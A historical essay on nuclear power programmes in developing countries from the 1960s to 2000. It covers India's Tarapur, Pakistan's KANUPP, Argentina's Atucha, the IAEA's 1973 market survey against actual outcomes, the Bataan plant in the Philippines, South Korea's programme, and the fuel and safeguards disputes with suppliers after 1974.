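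Pakistan's Karachi Nuclear Power Plant (KANUPP) was smaller and ran on natural uranium, with heavy water to slow the neutrons. Canadian loans covered much of the cost. KANUPP was also a turnkey project, but Lane (1975), in *Domestic Participation in a Nuclear Power Project*, notes that there were never more than 45 Canadians on the site, compared with 2,350 local staff. Much of the plant's value still came from abroad, including the reactor vessel, pumps and other specialised parts, because labour and construction services on site account for only about a third of a nuclear plant's cost.

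At 137 MW(e), KANUPP was the closest of the three to the small plant the IAEA had been looking for, but its capacity was still much more than a tenth of the Karachi grid's. In its early years it generally produced about half of its potential output, or less.

Argentina's atomic energy commission did its own feasibility study for a plant to serve Buenos Aires, then invited bids from several countries. It chose a heavy water reactor because Argentina had uranium but could not enrich it. Siemens, which had never exported a reactor, offered to finance the whole contract, worth about $70 million. Argentine firms did somewhat over a third of the work by value, mainly in construction. The plant, Atucha 1, started late, but it had a large city's demand to serve, and in 1975 it ran at about 80% of capacity.

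Pakistan and Argentina did not need to buy enriched fuel because their reactors ran on natural uranium, though both still needed foreign parts and heavy water. India depended on American fuel for Tarapur, which became a serious problem after 1974.

### Why these three governments bought

Geography helped the case for nuclear plants near Bombay, Karachi and Buenos Aires, which were large ports with concentrated demand. Bombay was also a long way from India's main coalfields. The IAEA sent a mission to look at sites around Buenos Aires in 1959. Manila had similar advantages and a favourable study, but the Philippines did not order a plant in this period. The study found that nuclear power "might" be competitive over a plant's lifetime, which was a weak basis for a loan.

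Finance and politics explain more. All three buyers got credit from the supplier's side, and India's terms were close to a gift. All three also had an atomic energy commission whose scientists wanted a power reactor and could get the country's leaders to listen. In India the prime minister was also the minister of atomic energy, and ThePrint credits Bhabha with acquiring the Tarapur reactors. Where the electricity utility made the choice, a reactor had to compete with dams and oil-fired stations that the utility's engineers already knew how to run.

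Rivalry with India may have influenced Pakistan's decision to buy KANUPP. The Karachi report of 1963 warned that India might use Tarapur to make nuclear weapons, and Pakistan ordered KANUPP within two years. The warning is evidence of alarm in Pakistan, but it does not show that alarm decided the purchase. Pakistan had been interested in nuclear power since the 1950s.

Governments that held back had good reasons. Lay told the US National Security Council in 1960 that technical problems and lower fossil fuel prices had slowed most large nuclear programmes abroad. Many developing countries had barely begun to use their own rivers and fuels. The IAEA argued in 1972 that it had not been such a bad policy to let the countries that could best afford it pay for the technology's "growing pains". The agency had an interest in excusing the slow progress, but Tarapur's cracks and reduced rating support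 its argument. In the same article, the IAEA estimated that developing countries would have 1,000 of the world's 50,000 MW(e) of nuclear capacity that year.

India also bought two heavy water reactors of about 220 MW(e) from Canada in the 1960s and later built copies of them itself, which would have been harder for a country that bought later. It was the only developing country that kept building reactors of that size in any number, because its own industry made them for its own grids. By 1972 South Korea, Taiwan and Brazil had each ordered a first plant, all of them American units of about 600 MW(e).

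## Power plant forecasts, costs and results, 1973 to 1995

While South Korea, Taiwan and Brazil were ordering their first 600 MW(e) units, the IAEA tried to estimate how many more orders would follow. In November 1971 it wrote to the 23 developing countries it thought most promising, and 14 agreed to take part in a survey. The IAEA's *Market Survey for Nuclear Power* (1973) forecast that these 14 would bring 52,200 to 62,100 MW(e) of nuclear capacity into service between 1980 and 1989. The agency counted about 5,200 MW(e) running or under construction in all developing countries at the time.

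### The market survey

Teams of experts visited the 14 countries between July 1972 and January 1973. The staff then forecast each country's demand for electricity, assuming that use per head would rise with income per head in line with worldwide data. If a government's own forecast was very different, they used both forecasts, so the result is a range. A computer program compared many combinations of nuclear, oil, coal and gas plants, added to the dams each country already planned, to find the cheapest. The analysts also checked whether each grid could withstand the sudden loss of a generating unit. The "market" was the number of reactors in the cheapest mix.

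The IAEA's survey estimated what a country would buy if it chose on cost alone and could borrow as much foreign capital as it needed. It put the total cost of all the fuel-burning and nuclear plants at between $22.8 billion and $26.7 billion, most of it in foreign currency. The IAEA said that its data were too rough to replace a feasibility study for any particular plant.

The survey was partly a response to complaints from many smaller countries that nobody sold a reactor small enough for their grids. Manufacturers showed almost no interest in anything below 400 to 600 MW(e) and supplied no usable prices, so the staff estimated prices themselves for units as small as 100 MW(e). The staff found no market below 200 MW(e), and units of 200 to 400 MW(e) made up only 3,200 to 3,500 MW(e) of the total.

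The forecast depended heavily on oil prices. The main case assumed they would rise 2% a year faster than general inflation. If they rose only as fast as inflation, the total fell to between 34,400 and 39,600 MW(e), and the market for small units disappeared.

According to Falls's *A Survey of Nuclear Power in Developing Countries*, the survey cost more than $600,000. The largest cash contribution, $75,000, came from the Export-Import Bank, which lent money to foreign buyers of American reactors. The bank's lending is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of the results, but the agency published its assumptions and showed how much changing them affected the results.

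### The forecast grows, then shrinks

On 23 December 1973 six Persian Gulf producers raised the posted price of their oil to $11.65 a barrel. Lane, in *The Impact of Oil Price Increases on the Market for Nuclear Power*, recalculated the oil price at which a reactor and an oil-fired plant would produce electricity at the same cost. It was $3.22 a barrel for a 400 MW(e) unit and $6.12 for a 100 MW(e) unit, so at the new posted price even small reactors looked cheaper than oil-fired plants.

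Lane assumed 8% interest and a capacity factor of 80%, but Pakistan's KANUPP was running at about 50% or less. At 50%, the same calculation gives a break-even price of about $9 for the 100 MW(e) unit. That was still below the new oil price, but it left much less room for a cost overrun, and no manufacturer was yet offering the unit.

In November 1974 an IAEA panel discussed an updated survey of 55 countries, which put the potential market at 150,000 to 200,000 MW(e) before the end of the 1980s. The table in the IAEA's *Power Reactors of Interest to Developing Countries*, however, adds up to about 220,000 MW(e) in 356 units, which would take $98 billion to finance. In its report, the panel called this sum "formidable" and warned that cheap loans like those some earlier buyers had received were less likely in future. It also said that the survey was not a firm forecast for any country.

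By 1977 the agency's forecasts were about half the potential estimated in 1974. The IAEA's *Nuclear Power in Developing Countries* attributed the drop partly to the recession of 1974 and 1975. The new forecast for 1990 was 78,000 to 129,000 MW(e), including Eastern Europe but not mainland China. National plans were often more ambitious. Brazil told the agency's 1977 conference that it expected to have 75,000 MW(e) by 2000. At the end of 1995 it had one working reactor of about 626 MW(e).

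The Philippines had already cut its plans because expensive oil, which made reactors more attractive compared with oil-fired plants, also damaged the economy that would have to pay for them. The market survey had not allowed for this damage. The government responded to expensive oil by saving energy and turning to dams and geothermal steam.

### The Barber report

The main dissent came from an American consultancy, Richard J. Barber Associates, in ERDA's *LDC nuclear power prospects, 1975-1990* (1975). ERDA was the US Energy Research and Development Administration, which commissioned the 547-page study, and an LDC is a less developed country. Strout (1977), in *The Future of Nuclear Power in the Developing Countries*, set the consultants' middle case beside the agency's assumptions for a 600 MW(e) reactor:

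| | IAEA assumptions | Barber's middle case |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost per kW | $420 | $712 |
| Discount rate | 12% | 20% |
| Capacity factor | 65% | 60% |
| Generating cost per kWh | 1.31 cents | 3.25 cents |

The agency had assumed that a reactor would cost less to build in a developing country than in the United States. The consultants thought it would cost more, but they expected fossil-fuel plants to cost more too, so this had little effect on the choice between the two. The discount rate mattered more. The agency used 8% in its main case in 1973 and tested rates up to 12% in 1974. These rates were close to what a borrower might pay. The consultants wanted the rate to reflect what the country could earn by investing the money elsewhere, such as in a fertiliser factory. Strout reasonably agreed, since a government short of capital gives up other projects when it builds a reactor,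 even if a foreign bank lends it the money at a low rate.

Nuclear power could still compete with oil at the higher rate. On the consultants' other assumptions, a 600 MW(e) reactor was cheaper than an oil-fired plant once fuel oil cost $6.90 a barrel at a discount rate of 8%, or $11.40 at 20%. The actual price, in the same dollars, was about $11.50. The consultants had a stronger argument about domestic coal and gas, to which the agency had paid little attention. A plant burning coal at $15 a tonne could generate electricity for 2.61 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 3.25 cents for the reactor. But if the country could have exported that coal for $45 a tonne, the reactor was the cheaper option.

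The consultants also ran a case deliberately unfavourable to nuclear power that assumed a capacity factor of 50%. The United States and four other industrialised countries had lower capacity factors in 1974. Kats (1986), in *Importing Insolvence*, put the figure for India's reactors up to 1985 at about 45%.

Strout cut the agency's estimate of nuclear capacity in 47 developing countries in 1990 from 167,400 to 73,900 MW(e), using many of the consultants' points and assuming lower growth in demand. Those countries ended the year with about 16,000 MW(e). The sceptics were right that the agency's estimate was too high, but Strout's was still more than four times the actual capacity.

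### Forecast and outcome

The table compares the 1973 forecast with the reactors that first supplied a grid between 1980 and 1989, at their design ratings:

| Country | Forecast, MW(e) | Outcome, MW(e) |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 14,800 | 650 |
| South Korea | 8,800 | 6,660 |
| Argentina | 6,000 | 600 |
| Yugoslavia | 4,800–9,200 | 630 |
| Egypt | 4,200 | 0 |
| Greece | 4,200 | 0 |
| Philippines | 3,800 | 0 |
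| Thailand | 2,600 | 0 |
| Turkey | 1,200–3,200 | 0 |
| Chile | 1,200 | 0 |
| Pakistan | 600 | 0 |
| Singapore | 0–2,600 | 0 |
| Bangladesh | 0–600 | 0 |
| Jamaica | 0–300 | 0 |
| **Total** | **52,200–62,100** | **8,540** |

The 14 countries connected 14% to 16% of the forecast nuclear capacity to the grid. South Korea's eight reactors account for more than three-quarters of that capacity. The other 13 countries connected three reactors: Embalse in Argentina, Krško in Yugoslavia and Laguna Verde 1 in Mexico.

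Even this makes the forecast look more accurate than it was. The survey assumed that all three of those plants, and one of the eight South Korean ones, would be running by the end of 1979, and it counted only plants opening after that as its market. So outside South Korea, none of the reactors in the forecast opened during the decade. By the end of 1995 the 14 countries had connected only three more reactors to the grid, two in South Korea and one in Mexico.

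Forecasts for rich countries were also far too high. A table in the IAEA Bulletin shows that in 1973 forecasters expected the world outside the centrally planned economies to have 1,070,000 MW(e) of nuclear capacity in 1990. It had about 280,000, roughly a quarter of the forecast. Counting all plants in operation, as the world figure does, the 14 countries had about 9,600 MW(e) at the end of 1989. The survey had forecast 55,700 to 65,600, so they had about a sixth of the expected capacity, or about a twentieth without South Korea.

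Much of the gap therefore had causes that affected every country. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, described them in *The International Nuclear Industry* in 1977. Governments first responded to expensive oil by planning to get the same amount of energy from other sources, and later by using less energy. Meanwhile, reactors and uranium had also become much more expensive. Poor countries had all these problems, and several that were worse for them.

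### Loans, delays and oil

Suppose a utility borrows $1,000 for each kilowatt of a new reactor's capacity and repays the loan in equal yearly instalments over 30 years. At 5% interest it owes $65 a year, and at 12% it owes $124. With a capacity factor of 70%, each kilowatt produces 6,132 kilowatt-hours a year. Capital therefore costs about 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour at 5% and 2.0 cents at 12%.

If the finished plant then stands idle for three years while unpaid interest builds up, the figures become 1.2 cents for the borrower with cheap credit and 2.8 cents for the other. If the plant also costs twice the original price, they become 2.5 and 5.7 cents. Together, the delay and the higher price add 1.4 cents for the first borrower and 3.7 cents for the second.

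Borrowing became more expensive just as the plants in the forecast needed financing. Gustavson and Howard (1979) explain in *An Economic Analysis of Nuclear Power Reactor Dissemination to Less Developed Nations* that manufacturers had sold their first reactors abroad at a loss to win markets, with subsidised loans from their governments' export banks. When the expected markets did not appear, manufacturers started charging closer to full cost, and buyers had to borrow more from private banks. In 1981, banks charged one another about 16% interest on dollar loans. The following year, Mexico told its creditors that it could not pay, and lending to much of Latin America all but stopped.

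Building reactors had contributed to these debts. By 1985 Argentina's atomic energy commission owed $1.8 billion abroad, according to Kats. Furnas, the Brazilian state company that ran the country's reactor, owed $5.5 billion in total at the end of 1983, though it also owned dams and power lines. Both countries cut their nuclear budgets by half or more, which delayed their unfinished plants and raised their cost further. The estimated cost of Argentina's Atucha 2 rose from $1.6 billion in 1980 to $4.2 billion, partly because of inflation.

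Kats, a critic of the industry, made some mistakes, such as saying that Brazil's first reactor was West German when it was American-built. But he had good evidence that buyers learned the true price late. A member of an Iranian review commission wrote that suppliers systematically underestimated costs at first and gave much higher figures only in the last stages of negotiation, when it was politically difficult to withdraw. In 1973 the IAEA estimated that a 700 MW(e) reactor in Egypt would cost $276 million. An internal Egyptian report in 1984 put the cost of a large reactor at about $4 billion. The reactors differed in size, and American prices had more than doubled in between, but those differences explain less than half of the increase.

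The explosion at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in April 1986 and the collapse in oil prices that year came too late to explain the missing plants in the table. The market survey allowed six to eight years between ordering a plant and opening it, so a reactor due in 1989 needed an order by about 1983. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 was early enough to have contributed, and it led to expensive design changes, but interest rates, debt and slower growth in demand fit the dates at least as well.

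Cheap oil helps explain why so little followed in the 1990s. On Strout's figures, each dollar off the price of a barrel saved an oil-fired plant about 0.14 cents per kilowatt-hour. Oil fell from about $28 a barrel in 1985 to about $14 in 1986, which saved 1.9 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is nearly the whole capital cost of the $1,000-per-kilowatt reactor at 12% interest. The fall also deprived oil exporters of the revenue that would have paid for reactors. Kats expected Mexico to abandon its second unit, but it opened in the mid-1990s.

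Small grids also limited reactor sales, and suppliers tightened their export rules after India's nuclear explosion in 1974. Gustavson and Howard concluded that costs and finance, not non-proliferation agreements, had slowed sales. They worked at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, and relied on a simple model of supply and demand. The table gives their conclusion some support, because Greece, Chile and Thailand had no reactor contracts for suppliers to refuse to honour.

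### Bataan

The Philippines signed a contract and paid for a reactor that never produced electricity. After studies between 1964 and 1972, the government decided to build one plant of about 600 MW(e) on the Bataan peninsula, west of Manila, and to follow it with similar plants.

General Electric and Westinghouse, the two leading American manufacturers, competed for the work. President Ferdinand Marcos, who was ruling under martial law, chose Westinghouse in 1974, and the parties signed the contract in February 1976. Westinghouse's agent was Herminio Disini, a businessman and friend of Marcos who was married to a cousin of the president's wife, Imelda. Westinghouse acknowledged paying Disini commissions but denied that any of the money was a bribe for the president.

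The plant was to cost about $1 billion and open in 1982. After Three Mile Island, Marcos stopped construction for more than a year while a commission examined the design, and Westinghouse then made changes. By 1986 the cost had reached $2.1 billion, or about $3,400 per kilowatt, according to Kats, and each further year of delay added about $130 million. The Export-Import Bank, which had helped pay for the market survey, had lent $644 million. At 12% interest and a capacity factor of 70%, capital alone would have cost nearly 7 cents per kilowatt-hour.

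Kats reports that the site lay within 30 miles of an active volcano and near an earthquake belt, and that landslides regularly blocked the access road. Communist guerrillas had shown several times that they could cut the power lines to the main grid. That grid was also small for the plant. The market survey forecast about 3,400 MW of capacity for the Luzon system, which includes Manila, at the end of 1979. A 620 MW(e) reactor would have been 18% of that, above the planners' usual limit of about 10%.

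Marcos fell from power in February 1986. His successor, Corazon Aquino, had promised during her campaign not to run the plant, and her government repeated the promise in March. The Chernobyl explosion a month later made it much harder to argue for running it. The order of events shows that corruption and distrust of the plant had largely decided the closure before the explosion, though writers often give Chernobyl as the reason.

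The government mothballed the plant and in 1988 sued Westinghouse in New Jersey. In 1993 a jury found that the company had not bribed Marcos. Two years later Westinghouse settled the remaining dispute for cash and equipment worth about $100 million, less than 5% of what the plant had cost. In the Philippines, an anti-corruption court ordered Disini in 2012 to give up $50.6 million in commissions. In 2021 the Supreme Court agreed that he had obtained money unlawfully, but decided that the evidence did not establish the exact amount, and ordered his estate to pay damages of about 1 billion pesos.

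The government still had to repay the loans, and it made the last payment in April 2007, 21 years after mothballing the plant.

The decision to leave the reactor idle is defensible, much more so than the decision to buy it for that grid and through that agent. The debt was the same either way, so by 1986 the choice depended on whether the electricity would be worth more than the cost and risk of producing it. At 70% of capacity, the plant could have replaced more than 5 million barrels of oil a year. In the early 1990s Luzon had blackouts lasting many hours a day, partly because the government had not replaced the missing capacity in time. But an accident at that site would have been hard to manage, and nobody knew how well the plant would run.

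### South Korea

In 1983 South Korea opened Kori 2, a Westinghouse reactor of the same basic design as Bataan's and nearly the same size. Yugoslavia's Krško and Brazil's first reactor belong to the same family. All three generated electricity for decades, so the technology cannot explain what happened at Bataan.

Kats gives three reasons for the relative success of South Korea and Taiwan: central control, fairly advanced industry, and a lack of other domestic energy sources. Central control does not distinguish South Korea from the Philippines, since both had authoritarian governments when they ordered their reactors. The two governments used their power differently. Marcos bought a single plant through a friend, while South Korea's state electricity company bought one plant after another and used each to prepare for the next.

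The South Korean power company bought its first three reactors under turnkey contracts with foreign firms. For the next six, each about 950 MW(e), it managed the projects itself and bought the main parts separately, which gave Korean firms more of the work. It ordered these units in pairs at three sites so that crews could apply what they learned on one unit to the next. For the two reactors that joined the grid in 1994 and 1995, Korean companies were the main contractors, and the American firm Combustion Engineering was a subcontractor that taught them the design.

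Demand for electricity made South Korea's nuclear programme affordable. The market survey forecast that the country would generate 77 billion kilowatt-hours in 1990, and it generated about 108 billion. The survey forecast 35 billion for Luzon alone, but the entire Philippines generated only about 26 billion. A new reactor in South Korea could so run at high output from the start and earn money to repay its loans. Like the Philippines, South Korea borrowed heavily abroad, but its exports were growing fast enough to earn the dollars it owed.

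South Korea's grid was also ready for a reactor. The country's first, which opened in 1978, made up about 9% of the capacity that the survey expected South Korea to have at the end of 1979, half of Bataan's share on Luzon. The Philippines could also develop geothermal steam and hydropower in smaller, cheaper steps, while South Korea had some coal but little else and would have imported most of its fuel without nuclear power.

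South Korea fell about a quarter short of the 1973 survey's forecast for new reactors, even though electricity demand had grown faster than forecast. In 1986 Kats reported that the country was cutting back its nuclear investment in favour of coal. At the end of 1995 it had 11 reactors, which supplied about a third of its electricity.

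## Dependence on foreign fuel, parts and permission, 1974 to 2000

The plutonium for India's nuclear explosion of May 1974 came from a research reactor that Canada had helped to build. The United States and Canada responded by changing the terms on which they supplied Tarapur, India's American-built power station, and KANUPP, the reactor Pakistan had bought from Canada, although neither plant had provided any of the plutonium. Both plants then generated much less electricity than before.

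### Fuel, parts, credit and consent

A reactor can use only fuel made to its design. Tarapur's fuel had to contain enriched uranium, about 17 to 21 tonnes a year, as Prime Minister Morarji Desai explained in the Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States to Put off Release of Enriched Uranium* (1978). India could make fuel from enriched uranium at a factory in Hyderabad, but like most countries, it could not enrich the uranium itself.

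A reactor that runs on natural uranium does not need enrichment, the hardest step to copy, but it still needs heavy water, which few countries produced, and fuel tubes made of a special zirconium alloy. Mian (2000), in *Some issues associated with Pakistan's Karachi Nuclear Power Plant (KANUPP)*, puts the plant's stock of heavy water at about 140 tonnes and its yearly losses at 3 to 4 tonnes. In early 1989 the plant spilled 40 tonnes, at least ten years' worth of ordinary losses, and had to shut down for several months.

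A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs spare parts as much as any other. Its refuelling machine, instruments and control computer come from the manufacturer or its subcontractors, and the electronics go out of date long before the reactor does. The owner also relies on the designer for safety studies and news of faults in similar plants.

Credit also makes the buyer dependent, because the buyer can still owe money after the supplier stops helping. Canada lent Pakistan KANUPP's $63 million price, with half to be repaid over 15 years and half over 40, so repayments were due to continue long after Canada stopped sending parts.

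Finally, suppliers usually want a say over used fuel. It contains plutonium, which a chemical plant can separate (reprocessing) for new fuel or for bombs. Under a 1971 agreement with the IAEA, inspections covered Tarapur's fuel at any Indian plant that held it. Using natural uranium does not avoid such demands. After 1974 Canada asked for a veto over reprocessing any material produced in KANUPP, which would have covered fuel that Pakistan made itself.

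### The new rules

The United States created the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, in direct response to the Indian explosion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2009). The group first met in London in 1975 and published its guidelines in 1978. Members agreed to sell reactors, fuel and other listed items only if the buyer promised not to use them for explosives and let the IAEA inspect them. They also agreed to be cautious about selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. Until 1992 the guidelines did not require "full-scope" safeguards, meaning inspection of all a country's nuclear plants, including those it had built itself.

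Canada and the United States required full-scope safeguards. The *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978* made them a condition of American exports of reactors and fuel, after a grace period of up to two years. In return, it committed the United States to reliable fuel supplies for countries that followed non-proliferation policies, and directed the president to seek an international fuel authority and propose a reserve stockpile. The stockpile could hold enough fuel for 100,000 megawatt-years of electricity, enough to run a hundred large reactors for a year. The restrictions took effect, but the fuel authority was never created.

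President Carter's administration had opposed the full-scope condition while Congress was drafting it. According to a State Department memorandum in the U.S. Senate's *The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980), officials feared that countries that had built reactors counting on American fuel would look for other suppliers or learn to make the fuel themselves. India, Pakistan, Argentina and Brazil all did one or the other, though Brazil had started before the Act.

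### Tarapur's fuel

The 1963 agreement committed the United States to supply all of Tarapur's enriched uranium for 30 years, a firmer commitment than any in Eisenhower's 1953 speech. India agreed to use only this uranium at Tarapur and to accept safeguards on it. P. V. Narasimha Rao, the foreign minister, described these terms in the Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981) and said the agreement had the force of a treaty.

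Fuel deliveries were delayed from 1975, after the United States changed its export procedures. In March 1978 a shipment of 7.6 tonnes due the previous September was still waiting for a licence, and Desai told parliament that the delays had already forced Tarapur to cut its output. Carter had promised Indian legislators in January that the fuel would come. But the NRC, an independent body, had to approve the licence, and three American environmental groups were asking it to hold public hearings.

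Desai conceded that the trouble arose from India's explosion, and he did not accuse Washington of breaking the agreement, since it had only delayed the fuel. He said he could have had plenty of fuel at once if he had signed the NPT, but that he would close Tarapur before signing it.

The Act's grace period then produced a legal dispute. India's next two orders, for about 38 tonnes, had gone to the NRC in September 1978 and August 1979, before the deadline for applications. The State Department thought they were exempt, but in May 1980 the NRC ruled that they were not, because the fuel had not left by March. Carter overruled the NRC in June, and Congress let his decision stand. A State Department official told The Christian Science Monitor, in *India pleased with plans by US to sell it uranium* (1980), that a major reason for the decision was the wish for closer ties with India during the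 conflicts in Afghanistan and Iran. Supply now depended on American diplomacy in Asia as well as on India's nuclear policy, which made it look even less predictable.

Only one of the two shipments had arrived by April 1981, when American officials told an Indian delegation to expect no more fuel and suggested ending the agreement amicably. In July 1982 they proposed that France supply the fuel instead, on the 1963 terms, and India accepted. French officials then asked for safeguards that would continue after 1993, and India and France were still arguing about this in October, as the Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982) records.

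France was supplying fuel to Tarapur by January 1984, but it declined to continue when its contract ran out in October 1993 because India still refused full-scope safeguards. Business India (1993) reported that the remaining stock would last until 1995, or perhaps a year longer with careful use, and that India planned to supplement it with plutonium from the station's own used fuel. China and Russia have also supplied Tarapur, according to NS Energy.

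### KANUPP's support

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, the state company that developed this type of reactor, had also agreed to share its research and operating experience with Pakistan for KANUPP's lifetime.

After adopting a stricter safeguards policy in December 1974, Canada asked Pakistan to accept new conditions for KANUPP, which was already running. The conditions included renouncing all nuclear explosions, even "peaceful" ones. The talks failed. On 22 December 1976 Canada announced that under future contracts it would supply only countries that had ratified the NPT or accepted full-scope safeguards. It also stopped its support under the existing contract. KANUPP lost its supply of fuel, heavy water, spare parts and technical information, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and Canada ended a $3.5 million deal for a factory that would have made fuel in Pakistan.

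Canada's suspicions of Pakistan were correct. Mian writes that Pakistan had launched a secret weapons programme in 1972, and that some Pakistanis had called for a reprocessing plant soon after the government ordered the KANUPP reactor. But Pakistan had not exploded a nuclear device, and IAEA inspectors already covered KANUPP, so it could reasonably feel that Canada was punishing it for India's bomb.

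### What the disputes cost

The table shows Tarapur's capacity factor beside KANUPP's energy availability, the share of its full output that the plant was able to produce:

| Year | Tarapur | KANUPP |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 61% | 31% |
| 1978 | 57% | 21% |
| 1979 | 53% | 3% |
| 1980 | 48% | 6% |
| 1981 | 53% | 18% |
| 1982 | 39% | 7% |
| 1983 | 52% | 18% |

Tarapur's figures for 1977 to 1979 come from the Lok Sabha's *Installed Capacity of Atomic Power Plants* (1980). The later figures are for years beginning in April and come from the Estimates Committee's *Department of Atomic Energy-Generation of Electricity* (1984). The figure for the last year is a forecast.

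To save fuel, Tarapur's operators cut the maximum power of each unit from 210 MW(e), measured before the station's own use, to 160. The government confirmed in the Rajya Sabha (1982) that missing American deliveries were the reason. A load of fuel contains a roughly fixed amount of energy, so at the lower power it lasted about 30% longer. Over the five years to March 1984 the station generated an average of about 1,760 million kilowatt-hours a year, 22% less than in 1977. At the 1984 tariff the difference was worth about 92 million rupees a year. The station's return on capital fell from 15.8% in 1978–79 to 6.2% two years later, against a target of 12%. Officials said, however, that Tarapur had more than paid for itself over its whole life.

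The fuel dispute caused only part of this loss. In 1982 one of the two units was out of service for 113.5 days, and officials blamed most such stoppages on faulty equipment. French fuel cost more than American fuel, and when it arrived, the operators kept the 160 MW(e) limit because of equipment trouble. But officials told the Estimates Committee that foreign suppliers were also restricting spare parts for Tarapur, which must have made repairs harder.

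KANUPP fared far worse, with availability averaging 43% from 1973 to 1976 and 14% from 1977 to 1982. The drop meant a loss of about 320 million kilowatt-hours a year. An oil-fired plant would have burned some 450,000 barrels a year to replace it.

*Nuclear Power in Pakistan* (Siddiqui and Qureshi 2005), a history published by the country's atomic energy commission, blames KANUPP's low output largely on the Karachi grid. The grid had grown less than planners expected, so operators kept the reactor below full power to limit the shock to the grid when the reactor tripped. The history adds that about 40% of the original team trained in Canada left for Bangladesh. Mian blames poor management. These explanations help explain why the plant never ran well, but the staff losses and the small grid date from the early 1970s and do not explain the collapse after 1976. The timing suggests that Canada's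 withdrawal caused it, though the spill caused the other very bad year, 1989, when availability was 6%.

Nuclear Engineering International gives KANUPP's lifetime load factor as 28.5%. Reactors of the same general type in Argentina and South Korea, whose owners kept Canadian support, had averaged about 85% by the end of 1997. They were newer and about five times as large, so the comparison favours them. India's Rajasthan 1, which is closer to KANUPP in age and design and also lost Canadian help, did slightly worse than KANUPP.

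### Home-made parts and new suppliers

Pakistan produced a test bundle of fuel in 1978 and began loading its own fuel into the KANUPP reactor in 1980. The reactor has used only Pakistani fuel since August 1990, according to *Experience in CANDU Fuel for KANUPP and Establishment of Supporting Facilities*. A plant to make the zirconium alloy for the fuel bundles followed in 1993.

Safety expertise was harder to replace. In the late 1980s Pakistan asked Canada for help with a worn fuel channel, and a Canadian team visited in 1989 and found many other faults. In November 1992 Canada's regulator advised that continued operation was "imprudent". Pakistan kept the reactor running and approved $32 million, about half the plant's original price, for a programme of safety work with Canadian help. Mian suspects that Canada returned mainly because an accident would have damaged the reputation of all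 its reactors. The reactor's availability averaged 38% from 1990 to 1997, still below its level before the cut-off.

Pakistan wanted more power reactors, but no country would sell it one until China agreed to in 1990. The 300 MW(e) plant at Chashma cost $560 million, which Pakistan paid in cash, and it joined the grid in June 2000. Because the plant runs on enriched uranium, Pakistan ended its dependence on Canada partly by coming to depend on China.

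India had more industry to draw on, and its factories made the steam generators and other critical parts for Rajasthan 2, the second reactor it had ordered from Canada. The unit entered service in April 1981, more than seven years after the first, but its lifetime availability by 1997 was 46%, twice that of the first unit. Most of India's later reactors of this type had even higher availability.

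In 1968 India's atomic energy department planned to have 2,700 MW(e) of nuclear capacity by 1980, but it had only 860 by then. It blamed weak industry at home and "restrictive practices" abroad, which it said had spread from heavy water to nuts and bolts. Officials admitted that one large Indian furnace had stood idle for two months for lack of coal. The foreign restrictions were real, but the target was also very ambitious.

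Argentina tried to reduce its dependence before a cut-off could stop its power plants. In April 1981 Carlos Castro Madero, the vice-admiral who ran its atomic energy commission, argued that it was unrealistic to expect developing countries to give a "blank cheque" on full-scope safeguards unless suppliers gave one on technology, equipment and services. He accepted IAEA inspection of whatever a supplier sold, but objected to conditions that suppliers added on their own authority, which he thought mostly protected their political and commercial interests and had nearly paralysed trade. He also argued that no existing nuclear power had obtained its bombs through a civilian power programme. He urged developing countries to help one another, as Argentina was doing by building a research centre in Peru.

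Castro Madero was right that a contract is worth little if one party can rewrite it. But a nuclear power programme also trains people and justifies plants that a weapons programme can use, and he served a military government. Argentina ordered its third power reactor from West Germany, whose terms were looser than Canada's, and a heavy water plant from a Swiss firm. In November 1983 he announced that Argentina had learned to enrich uranium at a plant it had built in secret. Argentina presented this as a response to losing American fuel for its research reactors. Suppliers could equally see the secret plant as proof that they needed to inspect more than what they had sold.

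In 1974 the United States, short of enrichment capacity, stopped guaranteeing fuel for new foreign reactors. In June 1975 Brazil signed an agreement with West Germany for up to eight reactors of about 1,300 MW(e) each, together with the technology to enrich uranium and reprocess used fuel. The United States objected strongly to the transfer of enrichment and reprocessing technology, but the two countries went ahead, with IAEA safeguards on everything transferred.

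The terms of the agreement offered Brazil almost complete independence. By the end of 2000, it had produced one working power reactor, Angra 2, which first supplied the grid that July. The German enrichment process never worked on a commercial scale, and Brazil's navy developed a different one in a programme outside safeguards. American pressure made the deal harder to carry out, but debt and slower growth in demand did more to stop the other reactors.

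### The weapons risk and the alternative of oil

The suppliers had a strong reply to the charge of abusing their customers' dependence. Senator John Glenn, who chaired the 1980 hearings, called India the one documented case of a country making a bomb from materials meant for a civilian programme. American heavy water had been in the reactor, and the United States had warned India against using American materials in that way four years before the explosion. Henry Rowen of Stanford University told the senators that Tarapur's used fuel held more than 1,000 kg of plutonium. By the IAEA's rule of thumb of 8 kg per bomb, that was enough for over a hundred bombs.

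Rowen called this plutonium a hostage because India said it could do as it liked with the material if the United States stopped supplying fuel. Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, saw the same danger but, unlike Rowen, argued for sending the fuel. Although India depended on the United States for uranium, the United States needed India's cooperation to keep the plutonium under inspection.

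The cut-offs failed to stop these two weapons programmes, and India and Pakistan both tested bombs in 1998. Canada's withdrawal also made KANUPP harder to inspect for a time. In 1981 the IAEA's Director General told the board that, because Pakistan was making its own fuel, inspectors could no longer be sure that no spent fuel had gone missing. They regained that assurance in 1983, after more than a year of talks and the addition of new cameras and fuel counters. The rules may have deterred other countries, but these cases cannot show how many.

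Demanding full-scope safeguards in new contracts was reasonable, because a buyer could refuse the contract. Imposing them on plants already built was much harder to justify, especially in Pakistan's case, because the owner could not return the reactor and choose another supplier. India's complaint is weaker because its own explosion had undermined the trust behind the Tarapur agreement.

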